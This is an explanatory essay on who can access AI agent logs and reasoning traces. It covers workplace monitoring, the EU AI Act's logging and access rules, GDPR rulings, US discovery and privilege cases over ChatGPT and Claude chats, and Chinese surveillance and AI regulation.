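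Reasoning traces could be worse for workers than the average form of monitoring because of what they contain. Ravid and colleagues rank the monitoring of personal thoughts and feelings as the most invasive kind, above tracking someone's location or typing speed, and they found few studies of it. A caseworker who thinks aloud to an agent about a doubtful claim puts similar material in the trace, and the agent may add its own guess about the caseworker's sympathies. Servers and factory workers knew what the numbers about them meant. Nobody has measured how people react to a written opinion of them that they may never see.

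It is also unclear whether encrypting the traces would help. The factory workers could see their curtain and knew when someone moved it. Encryption gives caseworkers no such signal, so they have to trust a description of who holds the keys. An office could make the protection more visible by notifying caseworkers whenever somebody opens one of their traces, delaying the notice if there is a genuine investigation.

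A large agency could test all this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning teams to three groups. In the first, managers could read every trace. In the second, they would see only totals. In the third, managers would also see only totals, but each caseworker would get a copy of their own traces. After six months the agency could compare stress, sick leave and the share of refusals that tribunals overturn. It should also count how often caseworkers question the agent's recommendations, because otherwise a team that has learned to hide its doubts might look like the best one.

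## What logging laws require, and whom they let in

The EU's AI Act will require the operators of many AI systems to keep logs and show them to regulators on request. It gives people affected by those systems a right to an explanation, but not to the log itself. Most of the logging rules do not apply until December 2027. For now, someone who wants to know how an AI agent handled their claim has to rely mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can give them access to parts of a record that the AI Act does not.

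### What has to go in the log

The logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others do jobs listed in the Act's third annex, such as screening job applicants or assessing who is eligible for public benefits. The list therefore covers an agent that assesses claims for housing support.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends on what it is for, whether or not a person is involved (Kowalski, 2026, in *AI Act*). A high-risk system would therefore remain so even if a caseworker gave the final approval. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and private companies that act on an authority's behalf.

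The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. Judging someone's finances from their bank statements probably counts as profiling. If so, a provider can't claim the exemption by calling the agent's recommendation "preparation".

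The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". These events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of daily use. For most systems, the provider works out which events qualify.

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, has a minimum list:

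- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If they confirm the wrong face, their superiors can identify them from the log, and so can the person arrested, provided somebody gives the defence a copy. Article 12 does not require the log to name whoever ordered the search. However, a separate rule on police searches for suspects in recorded footage generally requires authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative one whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The police must also document each use in the case file, so a record of who ordered the search should exist outside the log.

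Article 12 does not expressly require reasoning traces. A regulator could argue that a passage in which an agent looks for a pretext is plainly relevant to spotting risks. A provider could answer that the events to be logged are the inputs, tool calls and outputs, and that reasoning is only text produced along the way. Technical standards might settle the matter, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by the developer of a logging tool, names only two, both drafts.

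Some researchers think even a complete log of the system's own events would be too thin. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that many serious failures happen between people and the AI, when nobody is sure who is responsible for what or whether anyone checked. It proposes recording:

- when authority passes between a person and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
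- the points at which a person exercised oversight
- attempts to repair a misunderstanding
- signs of what an output was based on
- who owned the final decision

At the benefits office, such a log could show whether the caseworker opened the bank statements before accepting the refusal, and whether an agent the office calls an adviser actually makes the decisions. A tribunal would learn more from this than from the model's version number. But several of the extra entries describe the caseworker, so the proposal would also let managers watch their staff more closely. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot. These examples show what the scheme would record, but not how many failures it would catch.

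A log is also weak proof that anybody supervised the system. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that Article 14's requirement of effective human oversight is separate from the duty to keep a log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. An entry showing that somebody clicked to accept after 40 seconds doesn't show that they had the information to disagree. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share the work, no single log captures the whole decision.

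### Who has to keep it

Providers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the matching rule for deployers, in Article 26. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Six months may be too short to cover an appeal. Suppose the office refuses a claim in January and the tribunal hears the appeal in September. If the office kept logs only for the minimum period, it would have deleted this one in July. The applicant could argue that a suitable period for benefit claims must outlast the appeals process, but the log would already be gone.

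The AI Act's six-month minimum also gives operators a reason to keep personal data. The GDPR forbids keeping such data for longer than necessary, but the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen notes that necessity is often hard to quantify. It advises organisations that they can cite the six-month minimum to support their retention schedules. The advice is sound, but following it is a mild version of what the pessimists predicted.

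Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. With a closed model, the benefits office controls its own log but receives the reasoning only as a summary or an encrypted block. The company that runs the model has the full text, but it may not be the legal "provider". Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. If the office built its claims agent this way, it would owe the duties of both provider and deployer. The AI company would be only a supplier, with no duty under Article 19 to keep the reasoning, even though no one else could read it.

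The Act requires a supplier and a provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and since July 2026 it has allowed fines for breaking this rule. The office could ask for reasoning traces during the negotiation, but the supplier could reply that Article 12 doesn't mention them, so the office can comply without them. The Act also requires an original provider to help whoever converts its system into a high-risk one, but the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may do so.

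### What workers are told

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be "subject to" it. This rule would cover employees ranked by software. The agent at the benefits office logs its caseworkers' every click, but it assesses applicants, so it is less clear that the rule covers the caseworkers. If the head of the office later used an AI system to evaluate the staff from those logs, that second system would be high-risk, because the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use.

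Telling workers about a system also doesn't give them a say in it. Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that workers often learn of a system only after the decision to use it has been made, and have few ways to contest the system's own decisions. Yusifli traces this to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which deals mainly with the supply chain and little with the imbalance of power between employer and employee. Workers' options therefore depend heavily on national labour law. In Austria, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), employers need the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, to use some systems. If the council has not agreed, it can get a court to order the employer to switch the system off.

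### When the duties begin

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed them. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will supervise the rules.

| System | Logging and most other high-risk duties apply from |
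|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in the third annex, such as hiring, policing and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in service before these dates | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to the benefits office. If it starts using its agent before December 2027 and does not change the design, it could have until August 2030 to comply. But providers often replace their models, and the duties would begin sooner if a new model counted as a significant change, which it might. An office that wanted to avoid the duties would therefore have a reason to keep an old model.

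The amendment does not delay the right to an explanation, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027. An applicant who asked for an explanation under the Act today could expect a dispute over whether the right can be used yet.

Member states are also late in setting up supervision. By August 2025, each had to designate at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that normally checks product safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendment, reports that only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

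### Who can demand a log

Once the rules apply, access will look roughly like this.

| Who wants the log | What they can get | By what right | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Whatever it controls | It holds the log and must keep it (Article 26) | At once |
| Provider | Whatever it controls, plus incidents that deployers report | It holds the log and must keep it (Article 19) | At once |
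| National market surveillance authority | The provider's logs on a reasoned request, and cooperation from the deployer | Articles 21, 26 and 74 | No fixed deadline |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Data, explanations and inspections, for the systems it supervises | Article 75a | By a deadline it sets |
| Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights | Information kept under the Act, through the market surveillance authority | Article 77 | "Without undue delay" |
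| Court or tribunal | Whatever its own procedure lets it order | Mostly national law | Depends on the case |
| Affected person | An explanation, and a copy of their personal data | Article 86 of the Act, and Article 15 of the GDPR | No fixed deadline for the explanation; one month for the data, or three if the request is complex |

Operators and regulators benefit from this arrangement, but the affected person is the only party in the table with no way to access the log itself.

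The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order an operator to retain any data it considers necessary. If an operator ignores certain orders, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, which limits function creep. But it supervises only some systems, mainly those where one company or group makes both the model and the system built on it. Even then, it has authority over the company but not over an unrelated customer. If the benefits office had bought a finished agent from such a company, the AI Office and a national authority would have to cooperate to read the full trace of one refusal. The AI Office could demand the reasoning from the company, but the national authority would have to get the rest from the benefits office.

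The national authority may also have less leverage over a public agency than over a company, because each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined under the Act.

Suppose the applicant with the €900 deposit complains to the national authority. The Act lets anyone complain if they have grounds to think an operator has broken it. The authority can ask the office for the log and find the line about past appeals. It can then order the office to correct the system, but the Act doesn't give the authority the job of deciding housing claims or require it to show the applicant what it found. An equality body could ask the authority for the same records if it suspected discrimination. The amendment confirms that equality bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to approach the office directly.

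The tribunal can reverse the refusal, but its power to obtain the log comes from ordinary procedural law, which differs between countries. A new EU directive on product liability will help some claimants. For products sold after 9 December 2026, including software, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused benefit.

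The Act also requires some records about the system. Before first using the agent, a public body must assess the agent's likely effect on fundamental rights, describe how people will supervise it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The body must update the assessment if it considers that the relevant facts have changed. If a head of office added a line about past appeals a year later, that same person would decide whether the addition was a relevant change.

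### What the applicant can get

Under the Act, the applicant would at least learn that an AI system was involved, because deployers must inform people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 then lets the applicant ask the office for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office could reply that an AI agent had recommended refusal because the applicant's income was above the limit, and that a caseworker had agreed. That reply would be accurate, but without the log the applicant could not tell that it left out the line about appeals.

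The GDPR gives people more access. Under Article 15, they have a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment found the customer's credit inadequate. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, how it had reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet eventually disclosed information suggesting that the customer's credit was good, contrary to the assessment.

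The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. A complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Pamuk criticises this kind of counterfactual explanation for leaving citizens dependent on the organisation's word. The words "actually applied" are more useful to the refused applicant. If the agent applied a rule about past appeals, an explanation that mentions only income does not describe what it actually did.

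The Court also ruled on trade secrets, which Austrian law had treated as a general ground for refusing access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in each case. An AI company that keeps its models' reasoning secret to stop competitors from copying it could face the same procedure, and a judge could read one trace without making it public.

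The right to the "logic involved" normally applies only if no human took a real part in the decision, so the office would argue that its caseworker did. The applicant has a good reply in an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), where the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. An office draws strongly on its agent if its caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation within a minute.

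The right to a copy of personal data doesn't depend on automation, but three more of the Court's rulings suggest that it would give people access to only part of a trace.

| Ruling | What the Court decided | What it could mean for the agent trace |
|---|---|---|
| *YS* (2014) | Immigration applicants could see the personal data in officials' internal notes, but the legal analysis in those notes was not itself personal data | The office could withhold passages on how its rules apply |
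| *Nowak* (2017) | An examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data | The applicant could see the agent's opinions about them |
| *Pankki S* (2023) | A bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at the customer's data, but not who they were, unless that was essential to exercising the customer's rights | The applicant could see when the caseworker opened the file, but usually not the caseworker's name |

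These cases concerned human notes and bank logs, and courts may treat a model's reasoning differently. On a straightforward reading, the applicant would get the sentence recording that they appealed in March. The next sentence, containing the conclusion that the instruction to look for grounds applies, would win the appeal. But it is closer to legal analysis, so the office could try to withhold it. The applicant's best response would be to request it under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as part of the logic behind the decision.

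The GDPR may also cover reasoning that the office can't read. If the AI company handles applicants' data on the office's behalf, it must help the office answer access requests. That help should extend to personal data in the hidden reasoning, if the company still has it.

The access right could soon weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An office could use that wording to refuse applicants who want evidence for an appeal. By contrast, the Court has held that patients can obtain their medical records even if they want them for a lawsuit. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal.

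### Why the Court struck down a law on keeping records

A legislature that wanted stronger oversight could make companies keep far more than the AI Act requires, such as every conversation and reasoning trace for two years. EU judges have rejected a law of this kind for telephones and the internet.

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. Police could then use them to investigate serious crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that this was a legitimate aim and declared the directive invalid anyway. It gave several reasons:

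- The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
- It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data or what they could use it for, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access in advance.
- It set the storage period without regard to how useful different kinds of data were.
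- It did not ensure that companies protected the data well enough or destroyed it when the period ended.

The AI Act's logging rules are much narrower. They apply to particular uses of AI and do not give police a general right to search the logs. But AI logs are more revealing, because prompts and reasoning traces are content. The Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not cover the content of communications. A law that made AI companies keep everybody's conversations for the police would therefore be harder to defend than the directive was.

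The judgment supports two of the three views on AI records. The Court objected to the lack of rules on access, as people who want to divide access would. It also held that storing the data interfered with privacy whether or not anyone looked at it, and that people might come to feel they were under constant surveillance. Good rules on access can help justify that interference but do not remove it. In later cases the Court has allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security.

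### When a lawsuit stops deletion

In 2025, ChatGPT users learned that a promise to delete their chats can lapse quickly. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company in New York for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the chat afterwards.

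In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang had earlier asked whether OpenAI could keep the data in a form that protected users' privacy, and was not satisfied that the company had answered. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to people uninvolved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, noting that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

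A user who tried to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was holding the data for one lawsuit and the government was not collecting it. OpenAI said it kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could enter. The order did not affect ChatGPT's enterprise customers or businesses whose contracts required OpenAI to retain nothing, so organisations with bargaining power could still have their data deleted when ordinary users could not.

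The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the court approved. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside.

By then the publishers had also asked to read 120 million chats, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, because it estimated that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order too in January 2026.

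The judges reasoned that chats without any copied articles were still relevant, since OpenAI was defending its use of the articles as fair and the sample would show how people normally used ChatGPT. Stein found no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive way to collect evidence. OpenAI had cited a case that limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The court relied on three safeguards:

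- The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI held.
- OpenAI had to remove names and other identifying details.
- A protective order restricted who could see the chats and what they could do with them.

The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so it was not drawn from the deleted chats that the 2025 order had saved. The safeguards are real, but removing names is a poor way to anonymise text in which people describe their lives. Someone who knew the refused applicant could recognise a chat that mentioned a caseworker, a housing claim and a €900 loan from a relative.

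Optimists see this as a case of courts forcing a powerful company to open its records. It took large publishers with experienced lawyers about two years to obtain them. A housing applicant with a small claim could not run litigation on that scale, and the people whose chats were in the sample had no effective say in it.

### Whether an AI chat can be privileged

People often ask chatbots about legal trouble. If they asked a lawyer instead, attorney-client privilege would normally let them withhold the conversation from the other side. American courts also protect "work product", material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether either protection covers AI chats.

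In the New York case *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges used Anthropic's Claude to prepare notes on a possible defence, then sent them to the defence lawyers. The FBI found copies when it searched the executive's property, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities, so the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Sending the notes to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because the lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had done so.

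In the Michigan case *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employee sued a former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of the employee's use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the demand. People without lawyers prepare their own cases, so their drafts and thoughts can be protected as work product. Work product generally loses that protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to, and Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person to whom the employee had disclosed anything.

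Neither ruling binds other courts, and the two conflict less than they seem to. Privilege depends on confidentiality, which a provider's privacy policy can undermine, while work-product protection depends more on who prepared the material and why. Rakoff's reasoning also relied on the terms of a consumer service, so a business contract that bars the provider from reusing or disclosing chats might lead to a different result.

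Under rules like these, an applicant who used a chatbot to prepare an appeal without a lawyer would have a fair chance of keeping the chat from the benefits office. A caseworker who asked the office's own AI system for help with a grievance would be in a worse position, because the office would already have the log.

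## What authoritarian governments do with such records

Authoritarian governments use records about people to find likely opponents early and stop them from organising. The best measurements come from China, where one statistical study found that facial recognition helps police suppress unrest, and another found that surveillance systems lead to more political arrests. Both studies cover older kinds of record, such as camera footage and identity checks. No study has yet measured how governments use AI reasoning traces for repression, although Chinese police, prosecutors and prisons have begun to adopt the language models that can produce them.

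### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. They combined two datasets. The first lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as threats to boycott) that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020. The second contains 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They searched these contracts for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 with police and other security bodies. One of these, from Heilongjiang Province in 2018, was for a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

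The researchers then compared each prefecture (an administrative area between a county and a province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4. The police had bought only slightly more before the unrest, which suggests that they were reacting to it.

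Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked for unrest that arose partly by chance, because of the weather:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measures, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility.
2. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China.
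3. They measured how police purchases changed after the unrest that these combinations predicted.

This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but the estimate depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data. When the researchers repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24.

Testing whether facial recognition reduces unrest is harder. Police buy more of it in places with more unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues studied the kind of weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and facial recognition and cameras together cut it by about half.

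Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, plausibly because the police had more footage than they could watch until software could search it. If so, AI logs could also help suppress unrest once software can search them.

The weather was random, but the police chose how much technology to buy, so a force that bought a lot of it may also have had better informers or made more arrests. The researchers tested several such explanations and found that past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career incentives did not account for the result. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no similar effect. However, the estimate for facial recognition without cameras is imprecise, and in some versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

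The data also don't show what the police did with the software. They may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them. Some of the contracts may have been for other products from the same companies. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The companies gained as well. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers. These companies were also more likely to start exporting than companies that had won other government contracts in similar places. Police demand therefore helped pay for technology that businesses and foreign governments could buy.

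### More arrests, slower growth in welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) offers a theory of why dictators value such records. People usually hide their dislike of a dangerous government, so the ruler can't distinguish committed opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied. The ruler's best option is then often to pay for public services that keep the mildly dissatisfied content, because committed opponents struggle to organise protests without their support. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than paying for those services. The theory therefore predicts that surveillance leads to more arrests of committed opponents and less spending on everybody else.

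Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China introduced at different times in different places. Its first phase connected population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Petitioners in China take complaints to a higher authority, much like the applicants who appeal against the benefits office.

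The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. For each phase, Xu compared places that had it with places that did not yet have it.

| Outcome | Phase | Difference in places with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Local spending on welfare and agriculture | First | Slower growth |
| Known political prisoners | Second | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
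| Hospital beds | Second | About 2.4% fewer |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | Second | No clear change |

The range for security spending comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions, so the true effect probably lies between their estimates.

Xu describes the increase in prisoners as almost a doubling, but it amounts to only one extra known prisoner per county every ten years, or about 63 a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because Xu's data include only the prisoners whom human-rights groups and a US government commission could identify. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they were looking for, or that people had learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

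The evidence on welfare is weaker than that on arrests, because security budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting and several of Xu's measures of public services are indirect, such as the size of the grain harvest. But the shortfall in spending on services was about 60% larger than the rise in security spending, so the cost of extra policing does not explain the whole shortfall. If Xu is right, surveillance can harm people the police never investigate, because the government has less need to keep them satisfied.

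### Joined-up records in Xinjiang

The police system in Xinjiang, in north-west China, shows what a government can do when it links ordinary records to one another. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the advocacy group obtained a phone app that officials used to send information to the region's policing database. It hired a German security company to take the app's code apart. The process the app supported went roughly like this:

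1. Officials entered personal details, from the colour of someone's car to their height in centimetres, and the system linked them to the person's national identity number. It also received data on the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and on the use of electricity and petrol stations.
2. The system flagged departures from what it treated as normal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else or consuming an unusual amount of electricity.
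3. The app told an official to investigate and report back.
4. Officials considered people on the resulting lists for detention, and sent some of them to political education camps.

The app's list of suspicious behaviour included avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours. It also named 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. Officials had to investigate some people only because they were related to somebody with a new phone number or links abroad.

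A high electricity bill reveals almost nothing about a person's politics. It became dangerous because the authorities could use the identity number to link it to everything else they knew about the person and send a police officer to visit. Engineers recommend shared identifiers for agent logs, and a police force could use these in the same way to link a log to its own files.

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the live database. Its analysis is therefore strong evidence of what the authorities told officials to collect and investigate, but it can't show how many detentions began with a flag. The estimate that up to a million people were in the camps comes from other sources.

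Early versions of the system also wrongly classified some people as high risk, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The police had orders to follow the system without question. A detained person had no right to a lawyer and no independent court to approach, so a complete record of the error would have been of little use to them.

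### Language models in policing, courts and prisons

Most of Ryan and colleagues' report concerns newer systems, including language models. Their evidence ranges from their own experiments to advertisements by companies that want government contracts. They warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the reported capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. The table separates what outsiders have seen from claims and plans.

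| Area | Tested or observed by outsiders | Claimed by authorities or companies | Ordered or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Chinese models refused to describe politically sensitive images or left out important details | Tencent gives users risk scores and keeps audit logs | A state-backed laboratory wants to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean |
| Policing | Police traced and visited protesters in 2022, including some who had covered their faces, using older technology | Hangzhou and Weiyuan County have added DeepSeek models to their city or police data systems | A Shanghai township ordered software in 2023 that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered |
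| Courts and prosecutors | Two academics with inside access studied Shanghai's criminal case system | A model from the company iFlyTek was in use at 89 judicial bodies by October 2024 | Jiangsu Province invited bids in 2024 to upgrade its prosecutors' case software |
| Prisons | No outside test | Fujian's prison service uses DeepSeek to profile prisoners | A Jiangsu prison ordered patrol drones in 2024 |

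The examples in the third column come closest to what the pessimists fear. Fujian's prison service says its system builds a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and uses it to predict trends and plan how to manage prisoners. Hangzhou says it has integrated DeepSeek-R1. A police force that ran R1 on its own computers could keep all the model's reasoning about a suspect, but Ryan and colleagues report no case of a force storing or searching such reasoning.

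The evidence on Shanghai's prosecutors is better. Their case system, the 206 System, predates current language models. According to the two academics, who used data from 2018 to 2021, it weighed more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history, in decisions about arrest, detention and bail. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy.

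Shanghai has since added language models. According to official accounts, a prosecutor who disagrees with the model's recommendation to prosecute now has to create a further record by explaining why and filling in an approval form. The same applies if the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation. Both examples make leniency harder, and Ryan and colleagues give no examples that make severity harder.

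A benefits office could do the same by letting caseworkers accept a refusal with one click but requiring a written explanation and a manager's approval to overturn it. Every decision would have a human reviewer and a complete log, and the log would discourage reviewers from helping applicants. Shanghai's prosecutors also work in a system that rarely corrects their mistakes, as Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

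Ryan and colleagues' own experiment offers some support for the optimists. They asked models to describe about 200 images, most of them on politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When Chinese models left out sensitive details, their reasoning often mentioned caution or content guidelines. Readable reasoning thus gave outsiders evidence of censorship that the answers alone did not provide. But the readers were researchers in Australia, who could publish the results without the Chinese government's permission.

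The Chinese state also has less capacity than its plans suggest. Zhang, Xu and Liu did fieldwork at a county internet-regulation office in east China and described it as a "toothless tiger", short of technology, power and staff. The office coped by paying outsiders to monitor the internet, organising people to report posts and borrowing staff from elsewhere. Ryan and colleagues found that companies were still recruiting human censors in 2025 because software struggled with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what was politically sensitive. Language models could ease both problems if they became good enough, and their low cost would help understaffed offices most.

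### What China's rules make traceable

China also has AI rules that protect users, and some of these rules make users easier to identify. The rules differ greatly in legal force.

China's most concrete logging duty comes from its measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on much of what AI systems produce and hidden labels in the files. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may agree if it makes the user's responsibilities clear, but it must then keep a log for at least six months that includes who received the content.

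This helps people avoid being fooled by fake videos and helps investigators find whoever made them. It would also help investigators find the author of a cartoon about a mayor. China requires people to register for many services under their real names, so a provider's log may lead to a national identity number.

A technical standard from the same year gives providers a further reason to keep records about individuals. According to Ryan and colleagues, it recommends that they set rules for users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts, including temporary suspension. To do this, a provider has to count each user's violations. A set of test questions published to accompany the standard lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. Although the standard is formally a recommendation, providers have good reason to follow it because they must pass a government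 security assessment before releasing a model to the public.

The measures on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, have been binding since 15 July 2026 and require providers to get users' consent before training models on their chats. This protects against function creep, which matters because people tell a companion things they would never post publicly. But it restricts what the company does with the chats, and refusing consent for training does not stop the police from asking for them.

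China's newest policy on AI agents is mostly a plan. Three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued it in May 2026 as "implementation opinions", which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. Officials are only to "explore" a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers, capabilities and compliance certificates. They are likewise to "explore" using blockchain to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in important settings.

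The opinions use firmer language about users' rights. They call on officials to ensure that users have the right to know what an agent does on its own, that users have the final say over those actions, and that agents stay within the authority users have given them. They also warn against private data leaks, manipulation and emotional dependence, especially among children and older people. But they create no procedure for a user whose agent breaks these principles. The regulators say they will develop supporting policies.

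| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Require labels, and logs of who received content without a visible label | Binding |
| Human-like AI measures, 2026 | Require consent for training on users' chats | Binding |
| Technical standard for generative AI, 2025 | Tells providers to manage users who repeatedly break content rules | Recommended, with strong pressure to comply |
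| Agent opinions: registration, digital identities, verifiable behaviour | Would make agents traceable to their developers and record what they do | "Explore" |
| Agent opinions: right to know and final say | Would keep users informed and in control | A policy goal that needs further rules |
| Agent opinions: filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Would let regulators check agents and withdraw unsafe ones | A direction to regulators, to be applied under existing law and standards |

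The rights in the opinions belong to users. If a Chinese benefits office adopted an agent, the user would be the office or its caseworker, and a refused applicant would have to rely on other laws. One is China's Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on them. On paper, the applicant's position would be closer to an EU applicant's than many readers might expect.

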